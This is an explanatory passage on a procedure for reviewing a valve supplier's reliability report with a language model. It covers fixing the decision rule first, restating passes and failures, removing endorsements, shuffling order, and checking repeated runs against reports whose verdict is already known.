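Suppose a supplier's report on the shutdown valve opens with this summary: "Independently validated to the highest standards, the new valve achieved 99.6% reliability." The appendix shows that one laboratory recorded no failures in 500 trials and another recorded four in 500. The gas line can tolerate one failure in 1,000 demands. The table gives a procedure for reviewing the report, with the evidence for each step.

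| Step | What the engineer does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the threshold before reading | Sets the limit at 0.1%. The verdict on the trials will be "yes" if the whole 95% interval is below the limit, "no" if it is all above, and "uncertain" otherwise | Inference |
| Restore the denominators | Replaces "99.6% reliability" with the results of 1,000 trials | Tested on people's risk estimates, not on models' verdicts |
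| State passes and failures together | Writes "996 passed and 4 failed" | Zhang and colleagues tested a similar step on personal decisions |
| Compute the interval | Uses software to get 0.11% to 1.02% | Standard statistics; Jhang found that arithmetic steps closed the framing gap on problems with a calculable answer |
| Remove empty endorsements | Deletes "independently validated to the highest standards" and asks who did the validation | Christian and Mazor tested a related step on disputes |
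| Shuffle the findings | Puts each laboratory first in half the runs, keeping the test dates | Inference from experiments that found order effects |
| Repeat the run | Runs each version five times in new conversations | Established as a way to measure variability, not to correct a shared error |

The engineer has to fix the decision rule first because the rule can determine the verdict. For this gas line, the whole interval is above the limit, so the verdict is "no". But for a plant that can tolerate one failure in 100 demands, the same trials could lead to "uncertain" or "yes", depending on the rule. An engineer who chose the rule after reading a favourable summary could easily pick the one under which the valve would pass.

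Once software has applied the rule, the model no longer needs to judge whether 4 failures in 1,000 are acceptable. It can instead look for problems that the calculation misses, such as trials that the laboratories stopped early, or tests in dry air for a valve that will work in wet gas. There is no formula for finding these problems, so wording and order could still affect the model's answers. The last two steps of the procedure therefore matter most here.

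Two orders for the laboratories and two for the passes and failures give four versions, so running each version five times makes 20 runs. That is enough to reveal a large effect but could miss a rare error. If the model overlooks the wet-gas problem in 10% of runs, there is a 12% chance that it will identify the problem in all 20 and the engineer will not notice the weakness.

A second person should compare the standard version of the report with the original. Whoever rewrites the report decides what counts as evidence, and could delete a sentence about corrosion along with the praise. If a language model does the rewriting, the supplier's wording could influence what the model keeps.

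The procedure could also make a wrong answer look more reliable. If the rewritten report listed zero failures instead of four, all 20 runs might show that the valve had a perfect record. A majority vote would not help with an error the model makes more than half the time. If each run is independently wrong 60% of the time, the majority of 21 runs will be wrong about 83% of the time. To detect such errors, the plant should mix in reports for which it already knows the correct verdict, such as one with 40 failures in 10,000 trials and a limit of 0.1%, and count how often the whole procedure leads to approval.
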